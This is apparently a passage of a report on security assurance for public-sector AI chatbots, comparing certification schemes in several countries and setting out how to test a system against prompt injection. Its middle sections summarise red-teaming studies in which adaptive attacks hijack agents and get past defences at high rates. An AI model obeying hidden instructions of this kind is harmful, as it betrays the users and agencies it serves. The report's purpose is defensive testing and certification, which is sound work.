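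The Cyber AI Profile, now called the Cyber SI Profile, is further along but serves a different purpose. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general list of security outcomes, to AI so that managers can set priorities. Comments on the preliminary draft closed on 30 January 2026. NIST held three online working sessions in April and May, and the project page still lists its status as "Reviewing Comments". An agency can use the draft to look for gaps in its plans, but cannot obtain an authorisation or a certificate from it.

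### Principles and evidence in the UK

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has moved from checking products against long lists of fixed requirements to what it calls principles-based assurance. The assessor starts with a broad security principle, breaks it down into claims about the product, and asks for evidence for each claim.

For the chatbot, a principle might be that users should reach only the data they need. The agency's existing claim about other people's files would fall under this principle, with the login code and test records as evidence. If the agency later found a better way to separate the files, it could keep the principle and the claim and replace the evidence.

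This flexibility suits AI but leaves more to the assessor's judgement, so a buyer comparing two products would want to see the claims and evidence as well as the verdict. The centre has begun to approve private facilities that test suppliers' products using the method.

The UK government's voluntary Software Security Code of Practice (May 2025) comes with a self-assessment form that follows the same approach. A software company records how it meets each of the code's 14 principles and can give the result to customers. The government also planned a certification scheme, which would add an outside check. Nothing similar seems to exist for the AI code that became ETSI's standard. A British council buying a chatbot can ask for the software form, but it will have to write its own questions about poisoned data and hidden instructions.

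The council could hire an assurance firm to ask them. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024. They offer security work as well as services such as bias audits and performance tests. The government admits that the quality of these services is unclear. Some certificates of competence exist, but none came from a body accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

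The government considered certifying the people who do the work, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting the firms. It chose to certify people first. Certifying AI products was outside the roadmap's scope.

The government argues that it is too early to certify methods because many of the relevant standards are new and few firms have adopted them. A certificate might suggest that experts agree on the best method when they do not, and could discourage a firm from switching to a better one. Firms also combine methods differently for each client. Certification can also be expensive, and the government cites a 2021 survey in which companies complained about the cost of Common Criteria certification and an average wait of six months to a year.

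The government argues that accreditation requirements would be hard to write for all firms because their services differ so much, and that there are too few standards to check them against. The closest available option was a UKAS pilot for bodies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems.

These are good reasons not to accredit "AI assurance" as a whole, but weaker reasons not to accredit laboratories for one narrow task, such as measuring how often a chatbot obeys hidden text in a document. That would need an agreed test method, but not agreement about how to audit bias or explain a credit decision. Waiting also leaves councils without an easy way to tell a good firm from a bad one.

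Under the roadmap, a consortium that includes professional bodies and organisations involved in standards and accreditation is to help develop an assurance profession. In its first year, the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics, help produce a skills framework, and map the information assessors need from clients. Professional certification or registration would come later, perhaps starting with auditors. The government also set up an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with the first applications due in spring 2026.

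The work on access to information may help buyers sooner than the code of ethics. Assurance firms told the government that clients often do not provide the information they need, to protect trade secrets or because nobody has kept proper records. One possible answer is a secure computing environment in which an assessor can test a model without being able to copy it. The AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy technology.

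### Germany, Singapore and Ireland

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security publishes C5, a catalogue of security criteria for cloud services. The cloud provider hires an auditor, usually from an accountancy firm, who writes a report for customers. The office does not issue a certificate. A type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date, and a type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, often a year. German law makes a C5 report compulsory for many cloud services that handle health data.

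In 2021 the office added AIC4, a catalogue for cloud-based AI services that builds on C5. It covers data quality, bias and explainability as well as security. A provider has to assess threats to its model, test the model against attacks and deal with the weaknesses it finds. AIC4 is therefore closer to the agency's problem than C5 or FedRAMP. But it was published before most public bodies had considered buying chatbots, so the agency should check whether the auditor examined tests of prompt injection. It should also read the auditor's exceptions, because a provider can truthfully say it has a report even if that report lists failed controls.

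Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has voluntary guidelines on securing AI, and in 2025 it extended its two marks for organisations, Cyber Essentials and Cyber Trust, to cover AI. Cyber Essentials is for smaller organisations that need basic protection, while Cyber Trust, which has five levels, is for organisations with greater risks. Independent certification bodies check the applicants. A mark can show that a company controls which AI tools its staff use and what data they enter, but it does not cover any chatbots the company sells.

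The AI Verify Foundation, also in Singapore, launched a pilot in February 2025 that paired assurance firms with organisations using generative AI. The pilot tested finished applications, so it is more relevant to the agency's chatbot than a mark that covers the whole organisation. However, it was meant to develop common testing practices and did not set a pass mark.

*Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, from Ireland's NCSC, gives public bodies a risk assessment and guidelines with seven principles that draw on ETSI's standard. The centre also plans a table linking each principle to CyFun, a set of security controls against which Irish organisations can already be assessed. With this table, a hospital could reuse its existing evidence on passwords and backups and focus its new work on the model. A planned spreadsheet would let each project record its evidence, decisions and the person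 responsible for each risk. In June 2026 the centre still listed both the table and the spreadsheet as "coming soon".

The Irish approach is probably the easiest for a small public body to follow because it starts from work the body already does. But the body fills in the spreadsheet itself, and a complete spreadsheet can still contain poor evidence. A manager from another department could at least check a few entries against the system.

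### China's check before release

In China, a company needs the state's acceptance before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Under rules in force since August 2023, the company carries out or commissions a security assessment and files the results with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials review the documents and may test the service before the national office makes the final decision. A company that builds an application on an already registered model usually goes through a simpler registration. Services used only within an organisation are exempt.

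The main test comes from TC260-003, a technical document that a Chinese standards committee published in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded it in November 2025 and kept the same general approach. The 2024 document sets these pass marks:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
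| Training data, checked by keywords or a classifier | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

These numbers all concern content. The document lists 31 risks, beginning with material that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. Others include discrimination, breaches of business ethics and violations of privacy. The limit on refusals stops a company from passing with a model that refuses to discuss anything sensitive.

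The document calls for providers to watch for malicious inputs, including injection attacks, and to check their code for security flaws, but it sets no maximum success rate for those attacks. A chatbot could pass all five tests and still show one claimant another claimant's file, because none of the tests involves a case-file system. The refusal test comes closer to measuring resistance to attack, but a model that refuses 95% of plainly worded questions may refuse far fewer when an attacker rewrites them.

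The tests nevertheless allow two assessors to use the same questions, count the failures and compare the result with a published limit, which most Western schemes do not. The method could be adapted to test resistance to attacks by replacing the questions with letters that contain hidden instructions. The limits would need more thought, because a 90% pass mark allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, ten times the failure rate that the benefits agency chose for its chatbot.

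### Which route suits which buyer

| Route | Object | Requirements | Assessor | Who decides | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agency authorisation | A system in one agency | Controls from SP 800-53 | The agency's assessor | The authorising official | Until the official's end date, or for as long as monitoring supports it |
| FedRAMP 20x | A cloud service | 2026 rules and Key Security Indicators | The provider and an independent assessor | FedRAMP certifies; each agency authorises | While the provider meets continuing duties, with a yearly assessment from 2027 |
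| UK principles-based assurance | A product | Principles and claims | An approved test facility | The buyer | Depends on the product and the evidence |
| C5 and AIC4 | A cloud service, or an AI service in the cloud | The German office's criteria | An independent auditor | The buyer, who reads the report | The date or period in the report |
| Singapore's marks | An organisation | Cyber Essentials or Cyber Trust | A certification body | The certification body | Two years for Cyber Essentials, three for Cyber Trust |
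| Ireland's resources | A public body's AI project | Seven principles, with links to CyFun planned | The project team | The public body | No fixed period |
| China's filing | A generative AI service for the public | The state's rules and standard | The provider or a hired assessor, then officials | The Cyberspace Administration | Until a major update calls for a new assessment |

A US federal agency needs its own authorisation, whatever certifications its supplier holds. It should look for a FedRAMP certification for the underlying cloud service and spend most of its effort on the software and permissions it adds. An American city does not have to follow the federal process, but it can copy the most useful part by naming one official who must accept the risk in writing.

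A British council with a capable security team can use principles, claims and evidence to question a supplier. A council without one would do better to hire a firm and ask to see anonymised reports of similar tests, since no official mark yet identifies good firms. An Irish public body can start with the national guidelines and bring in an outside tester if the system handles sensitive files.

A German buyer whose main worry is the supplier's cloud would naturally request a type 2 C5 report, along with an AIC4 report if the supplier has one. Singapore's marks suit a buyer who wants to know whether a small supplier takes basic precautions. A company must complete the filing or registration to offer a chatbot to the public in China. A foreign buyer of the same chatbot should treat the result as evidence about its content and ask separately for tests of hidden instructions and access to files.

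## Testing the system against attack

Most of these schemes leave the buyer or the supplier to decide how many successful attacks are too many. The benefits agency set its limit at one successful attack in 100 for text hidden in uploaded letters. To check that limit, a tester has to decide what the attacker wants, knows and can access, how many attempts to make, and what counts as a success. Different choices can produce very different results for the same chatbot.

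### From a claim to a test

The attacker's goal comes from the agency's claim about requests for money or bank details. A letter counts as a successful attack if it makes the chatbot ask for a card number, but not if it only makes the chatbot rude.

The tester next decides how much access the attacker has to the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels. An attacker with full access can read the model's parameters and follow its internal calculations. One with partial access sees the model's answers and the probabilities behind them, and one with the least access sees only the answers. The fraudster with the template letter has the least access because he uses an ordinary claimant's account.

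The fraudster may still know how the chatbot's defences work, perhaps from a tender document or a former employee. Nasr and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps against a defence called MELON, which runs the model a second time on a harmless task and raises an alarm if it takes the same actions as in the first run. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with that knowledge. Security engineers usually assume that attackers know the design, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the design leaks. The agency should therefore show the testers the chatbot's standing instructions and filters, even though most fraudsters will never see them.

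The tester also has to decide what the attacker can change. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let their attacking program change the wording, format and position of a hidden instruction on a web page, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. For the chatbot, the tester could rewrite the letter but not the claimant's question or the agency's guidance.

Testers should base their number of attempts on how many a real attacker could make. If an account may upload 20 letters a day, its owner can make 600 attempts in a month. The agency could lower this number by limiting uploads, although a fraudster with several accounts would get round the limit.

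When an attacker wants the chatbot to take an action, such as opening a certain file, a program can easily check whether the attempt succeeded. Text is harder to judge, because a harmless warning such as "We will never ask for your bank details" contains much the same words as a fraudulent request. In the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a program checked the agent's actions in most scenarios, and a language model graded its visible reply. Nasr and colleagues warn that an attack can also fool such a grader, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand. The agency could have a model grade every answer, and a person read all the apparent successes and a sample of the failures.

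The tester should write down the acceptance threshold before the test begins. Someone who has already seen four attacks succeed in 300 attempts will be tempted to find reasons not to count two of them.

### The kinds of test in the draft standard

CEN and CENELEC's draft, prEN 18282, has a verification and testing clause with separate headings for five kinds of test. The examples below apply those headings to the chatbot and are not requirements from the draft.

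| Heading in the draft | Example for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Poisoning resistance testing | Put a false telephone number in a copy of the guidance and see whether the nightly comparison finds it before the chatbot repeats it |
| Adversarial testing | Upload letters with hidden instructions and count the requests for bank details |
| Confidentiality testing | Try to make the chatbot reveal its standing instructions or the guidance on fraud checks |
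| Model or algorithm exploitation testing | Look for a weakness in the model itself, such as losing track of its instructions when a letter is very long |
| Composite and red-team testing | Give a team a month to find a named claimant's address by any combination of methods |

The headings on adversarial testing are the most detailed. They cover how to choose relevant attacks, how to design and run the test, and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge. Acceptance criteria have their own heading.

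The assessor can accept the agency's claim about other people's files only if no attack succeeds, but needs statistics to assess the claim about hidden text.

### How many attempts are enough

If a tester uploads 300 letters with hidden instructions and none of them works, the true success rate could still be above zero, because the tester may by chance have chosen only letters that fail.

Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds, and suppose that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the chances of another. The probability that one attempt fails is 1 − p, and the probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the value of p at which a run of n failures would have only a 5% chance:

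(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 attempts, the 95% upper bound, p, is 0.0099, or just under 1%. If the true success rate were any higher, 300 failures in a row would happen less than one time in 20. Medical researchers use the same formula for small trials in which no patient has a harmful reaction, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains.

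Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The tester therefore needs about 3,000 attempts without a success to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

Each successful attack increases the number of attempts needed to bring the upper bound down to 1%. If one attack works, the tester needs about 473 attempts in total. If three of 300 work, the observed rate is 1%, but the upper bound is about 2.6%. The agency should therefore specify in its claim whether the limit of one in 100 applies to the observed rate or to the upper bound. If one attack in 300 worked, the chatbot would meet the limit on the observed rate but not on the upper bound.

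If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A fraudster who tried 100 times against a chatbot that exactly met the agency's 1% limit would therefore have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). At a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, the chance would be about 10%.

### Why attackers do not behave like a random sample

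Both formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose one letter in 100 works every time and the other 99 never work. A fraudster who picks a letter at random and sends it to 5,000 claimants will deceive 50 on average, but has a 1% chance of deceiving all 5,000 and a 99% chance of deceiving nobody. A fraudster who first tests the letters on their own account will find the one that works and send only that.

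The upper bound also applies only to the kinds of attack the tester sampled. A polling company can draw conclusions about all voters from a few hundred chosen at random, because the others don't change their opinions to defeat the poll. But an attacker reads the chatbot's refusal, changes the letter and tries again, moving closer to attacks the tester missed.

Even the tester's own attempts may not be independent. If a laboratory makes 300 letters by changing names and dates in ten templates, it has tested little more than ten ideas, and the calculated bound of 1% will be far too low.

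### The American evaluation of January 2025

In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) showed how much a test's results depend on the attacks used. The evaluation, described in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, used agents built on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models available at the time.

The staff used AgentDojo, a free testing framework from the university ETH Zurich. It simulates an agent in four settings: an office workspace, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. In each scenario, a user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the agent comes across data containing an attacker's instructions to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

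The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and testers from the UK institute then developed new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the office tasks. The best new attack worked 81% of the time on office tasks that they had set aside, so its success did not depend on the details of the tasks used to develop it. The new attacks also worked well in the other three settings, which the testers had not used during development.

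The model was the same in both measurements. A buyer who had seen only the 11% would have concluded that it usually resisted hijacking.

CAISI also compared five attacker's tasks, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. On average, a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time. When the staff made 25 attempts at each attack, the average rose to 80%. It would have been close to 100% if every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success. Some attacks must therefore have failed nearly every time while others worked easily, so the average for a single attempt cannot be used to calculate the success rate over repeated attempts.

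CAISI also recommends reporting each task separately, because an average hides how much the tasks differ in harm. Stealing files succeeded less often than average but would do far more harm than sending a harmless email. Running a malicious program was dangerous and often succeeded. An average that combined requests for bank details with rude answers would be nearly useless to the benefits agency.

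### Results since then

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, published attacks on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, models trained by trial and error, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Fixed attacks had succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against two of the defences, one that marks the trusted text and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The adapted attack succeeded against these more than 95% of the time.

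The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selection of scenarios, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours people partly because hundreds of them were competing against one program, but it is still a good reason not to rely on automated attacks alone. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power, so their results show that a capable attacker can beat these defences, but not how often an ordinary fraudster would.

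Dziemian and colleagues reported much lower rates from their competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are low partly because the organisers divided successes by all attempts, including participants' early experiments. Even against Claude Opus 4.5, participants found at least one successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted.

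*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) distinguishes "attack success rate", the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's action, from "Success@N", the share in which at least one of N separate attempts works. The agency's limit of one in 100 applies to single attempts, but Success@N better describes the danger from a fraudster who can keep trying.

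Participants in the competition could see the conversation up to the point where their text appeared, and they knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers often would not have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. That claim seems too strong, because participants usually also had to keep the agent's reply from revealing the attack, and a more skilled attacker might have done better.

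The results are also less precise than they appear. In the competition, 4.82% of attempts against agents that use tools succeeded, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is about as narrow as the formula for independent attempts would give, but the attempts were not independent, because participants reused attacks that worked. One person contributed 63 nearly identical successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models.

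When the organisers reran a selection of successful attacks, at least half of those that had beaten a Claude or GPT model beat the same model again. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while attacks that had beaten the weakest models seldom worked on the strongest. A laboratory can therefore use its best old attacks as a quick first check, and run a more expensive test only if the model passes. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the centre will use data from the competition to improve its own measurements.

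Reflection, an AI developer whose model is taking part in a related contest, says in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that the organisers had held the competition six times by August 2026. Newer models resist the old attacks much better. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that, by autumn, attacks saved from the competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

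To test whether this meant the problem was solved, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an attacker from 16 AI agents that share notes and can make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. The attacker always tried to make the model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. A model that avoided the action had therefore ignored the hidden instruction, rather than merely recognising something dangerous.

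The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and all 320 in 66%. Three leading models with published parameters, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each held out in only 1%. Google had switched off the usual protections around its own models, so a finished Gemini product would probably do better.

The experiment also shows how an adaptive attacker can succeed more often than a statistical bound suggests. When an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ran the attack on Gemini 4 Argon, it succeeded in none of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts. The formula for a test without successes would put the upper bound at 3% of scenarios. When Gemini 4 Argon ran the attack on itself, it succeeded in 13% of the same scenarios with the same number of attempts. The bound was correct for the weaker attacker, but a buyer would have been wrong to apply it to a stronger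 one. A laboratory should therefore record which model it used to generate attacks, and a result obtained with last year's model deserves less trust.

Chen and colleagues started with hidden instructions that a browsing agent had encountered on real websites. The unchanged instructions succeeded on only a few percent of tasks. When a program revised them in response to the agent's behaviour, they succeeded on 79% of tasks on average, and on 95% against the weakest agent. Most attacks now on the web may therefore be poor, but this gives the agency little protection from an attacker willing to experiment.

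Their study also measured false alarms. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general-purpose models they used as detectors, wrongly flagged about one harmless page in seven. If the agency's filter wrongly flagged claimants' letters at a similar rate, thousands of people might be unable to submit genuine evidence. A test therefore needs harmless letters as well as malicious ones, because otherwise a chatbot that rejects every document will get a perfect score.

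Adaptive attacks do not defeat every defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested five defences that had almost completely stopped fixed attacks on an agent built on an older model, GPT-4o mini. Adapted attacks got past all of them except Progent, which works outside the model to enforce rules on the agent's use of tools. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that Progent held up well, with a standard attack succeeding 4.2% of the time and an adapted one 2.6%. That study used a single handwritten adaptive attack, so a better one might succeed more often. Still, these results support the agency's decision to protect case files with program code rather than instructions to the model.

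### A mathematical guarantee against small changes

Nasr and colleagues point out that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Some image classifiers have a stronger assurance called certified robustness, which is a proof that no change to an input, up to a stated size, will change the classifier's answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved such a guarantee for a method that works with very large neural networks.

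Randomised smoothing makes many copies of a photograph and adds random noise to every pixel of each copy. An ordinary classifier labels all the copies, and the smoothed classifier gives the most common label as its answer. The noise follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common label, and pB the probability that it receives the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every altered photograph within a distance R of the original:

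R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For a probability of 0.9 it gives about 1.28, and for 0.1 about −1.28. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, then R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The distance between two photographs is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Computers usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. An attacker limited to a distance of 0.64 could change one value by about 163 steps on that scale, or 1,000 values by about five each.

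The guarantee works because an attacker who alters the photograph also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the classifier cannot treat them very differently. Cohen and colleagues showed that, with only two labels, the worst possible classifier separates the clouds with a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. For that classifier, a shift of length d reduces the probability of the original label from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. The original label keeps its majority as long as this probability is above one half, so d must be less than σ × Φ⁻¹(pA). With the same numbers as before, the limit is again 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

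Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large neural network, so the laboratory estimates it from a sample of noisy copies. The formula for independent attempts is valid here because the laboratory draws the noise at random and the attacker cannot influence it. If all 300 noisy copies in a sample receive the same label, the laboratory can be 95% confident that pA is at least 0.99. With σ at 0.5, that gives a radius of about 1.16.

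The noise also makes photographs harder to classify. On ImageNet, a large collection used to test image classifiers, Cohen and colleagues' system with σ at 0.5 labelled 57% of unaltered photographs correctly. For 37% of photographs, its label was provably correct under any change up to a distance of 1. More noise can increase the guaranteed distance but lowers accuracy further.

Many realistic attacks also fall outside the guarantee. If a banned football supporter wears patterned glasses that change 2,000 pixel values by 100 steps each, the altered image is at a distance of about 17.5 from the original, so the stadium would need to test the glasses themselves.

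The guarantee does not cover prompt injection. The method adds a small amount of bell-curve noise to the input, which is possible with pixels but not with words, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains. Researchers have adapted it to text by limiting how many tokens the attacker may change. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) combines limited changes to tokens with small changes to an image. For models that read both images and text, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies only the image. A limit on changed words would not help against the fraudster, who writes the whole template letter and can add as many sentences as necessary.

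A related guarantee might eventually protect the agency's guidance collection. *SMSR* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's stored memory, assuming that the attacker controls only a limited number of the entries the agent might retrieve. The guarantee could suit a collection in which a criminal had edited one or two pages out of thousands.

### What a test report must state

Laboratories do not yet have an agreed format for reporting attack tests. CAISI has observed that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* adds that common ways of reporting results can hide assumptions, confuse different measures of performance and misstate uncertainty. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in 2026, described consistent practices as only beginning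 to emerge. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover red-team tests or tests of agents.

Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, writes that a prospective user needs to know a test's conditions, its uncertainty and how far the results apply in the user's own setting. For an attack test, the report should therefore state:

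- the exact versions of the model, software, standing instructions and filters, with the settings and dates
- the claim, the success rule and the acceptance threshold, and whether the tester fixed them before the test
- what the attackers knew, what they could change and how many attempts they had
- where the attacks came from, whether the testers adapted them to this system, and how much time and computing power they used
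- the number of scenarios, attempts and successes for each attacker's goal, with the rate per attempt and the share of scenarios in which any attempt worked
- the uncertainty, and the assumptions behind the calculation
- how the testers judged success, and how many judgements a person checked
- how often the system rejected harmless inputs or failed to complete ordinary tasks
- what the testers left out, and any tests that they could not finish
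- who carried out the test, who paid for it, and what other business the two have with each other

The certification body and the supplier also need the successful attacks, so that they can repeat them and check any repair. The public version should leave the attacks out. Dziemian and colleagues shared their full data with the British and American institutes but published only 95 attacks on an open model, none of which had worked on any closed model.

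Suppose a laboratory reports that in two of 700 tests, a letter made the benefits agency's chatbot ask for bank details. The observed rate is 0.3% and the calculated upper bound is 0.9%, so the chatbot meets the agency's limit by either measure. But both successes came from the same letter, which also worked in 18 of 20 further attempts. A fraudster who found this letter could deceive most of the claimants who uploaded it. The agency should not launch the chatbot until its programmers have fixed how it responds to that letter and the testers have tried to get round the fix.

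## Keeping assurance valid when the system changes

Suppose the agency's programmers fix how the chatbot responds to the letter that worked 18 times out of 20, the testers fail to get round the fix, and the chatbot goes live in January. In March the supplier replaces its model with a newer one at the same address and under the same name, so the agency's software starts using the new model without anyone at the agency changing anything. The test report still describes the chatbot with the old model.

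### Which changes call for new tests

The agency should decide in advance how to respond to each kind of change, because staff who want to release a feature quickly will be tempted to call the change minor.

| Change | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staff add a page of guidance through the usual approval process | Record it | The assessment covered the approval process |
| The chatbot starts searching a charity's website | Retest part | Outsiders can now put text in front of the model without uploading a letter |
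| Programmers reword the standing instructions | Retest part | The new wording may change how the model treats hidden text, but not which files the code opens |
| The supplier changes the model | Retest part | Every result that depends on the model's behaviour is out of date |
| A researcher publishes a new attack | Retest part | The chatbot is the same, but the testers never tried this attack |
| The supplier retrains the model on claimants' conversations | Reassess the whole | The assessment left out training, and the model might now reveal what claimants wrote |
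| The chatbot gains a tool for changing bank details | Reassess the whole | The assessment assumed that the chatbot could not change a case file |
| The chatbot starts advising caseworkers on eligibility | Reassess the whole | It has a new purpose, new users and new reasons for people to attack it |

The partial retest is still a large job after the model changes. The testers have to repeat the tests with malicious and harmless letters and the attempts to extract the standing instructions, but they can skip inspecting the code that restricts access to files. To avoid surprises, the agency can require the supplier to keep a fixed version available and give notice before retiring it. This only postpones the retest, since suppliers eventually retire old models.

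Urgent security patches are an exception to testing before release. If criminals are already exploiting a flaw in the web server, the agency should install the patch and test afterwards.

Small changes can also add up. If each of ten rewordings makes hidden instructions slightly more effective, a tester who compares each version only with the one before may never notice a problem. The agency should compare every version with the original limit of one success in 100, and reassess the whole chatbot once a year even if no single change requires it.

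### Assurance continuity under the EUCC

Certification schemes have long had to deal with products that change. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets out the EUCC's rules for this, called assurance continuity. To keep a certificate after changing a product, the holder sends the certification body an impact analysis that describes each change and its effect on assurance. If the body agrees that the changes are minor, it adds a maintenance report and the certificate remains valid. After a major change, the laboratory re-evaluates the product, reusing earlier results that still apply.

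*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), an amendment by the European Commission, defines a major change as one that "may adversely impact the assurance" in the certificate. Several minor changes can together count as major. The amendment's examples of major changes include a change made to fix an exploitable vulnerability.

A certificate holder may sell a product as certified only if it is identical to the one the laboratory evaluated. Until a repaired version has been re-evaluated, customers may therefore have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and the repaired version without a certificate.

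The EUCC reduces this problem by letting the laboratory assess the holder's patching process during the original evaluation. The holder can then release a patch for a critical vulnerability while the laboratory re-evaluates the product, as long as the holder submits the patch within five working days. The holder only has to report a patch that falls outside the target of evaluation. The holder can also agree certain minor changes in advance and send them to the laboratory for review when making them.

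A new language model would seldom count as a minor change, because it may well affect how well the system resists hidden text. Monthly updates would therefore cause the same difficulty as the clinic's monthly retraining of its X-ray model.

Attackers can also improve while a product stays the same. In that case the original laboratory carries out a "re-assessment", which concentrates on the vulnerability analysis. Using the same laboratory saves time, but its staff may be slow to see what they missed before. A certificate normally lasts no more than five years, which is a long time for a claim that a language model resists attacks.

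### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. A modification is substantial if it is made after launch, the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment, and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

Suppose the agency has assessed the version of its chatbot that advises caseworkers, and its technical documentation includes a plan to adopt new versions of the same supplier's model if they have no new tools and pass the agreed attack tests. An update within those limits should not count as a substantial modification. The Act states this explicitly for systems that keep learning after launch, if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them. The agency would have a much weaker argument if it had written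 only "the model may change", because nobody could have assessed such an open-ended plan.

The provider makes the initial judgement about whether a change is substantial. For most uses in Annex III, it also carries out any new assessment. An authority can later disagree with either the judgement or the assessment.

The transitional rules may discourage useful changes. If the agency launches its system before December 2027, a significant design change would end the system's temporary exemption from Article 15. The Act's introductory text treats such a change as roughly equivalent to a substantial modification. To keep the exemption, the agency might put off a redesign that would make the chatbot safer.

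### Continuous monitoring in American agencies

US federal agencies monitor a system after authorising it. Under NIST's framework, an official may grant an "ongoing authorization" with no fixed end date if monitoring provides enough information to keep judging the risk. The official reviews the decision at set intervals and after events such as a new threat or a significant change to the system.

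The main advantage is that a named person remains responsible after launch. But an official who sees only a monthly count of unpatched servers will not learn that the model has changed. The agency's monitoring plan should therefore require a review whenever the model version changes, even if the supplier's cloud service keeps its certification.

### Turning requirements into automatic checks

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), or TS 104 008, describes how to automate much of this monitoring. When it launched the specification in January, ETSI (2026) argued that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for systems that keep changing. The AI Act does not require this method, which has five main steps:

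1. The provider collects the requirements that apply to its system from laws, standards and its own policies.
2. It turns each requirement into one or more metrics, with a threshold and a way to take the measurement.
3. Software takes the measurements at set times, whenever a new model goes live, and after warning signs such as a security anomaly.
4. The software compares the results with the thresholds and updates the system's conformity status.
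5. If the system fails, the provider makes a correction, and the next measurements show whether it worked.

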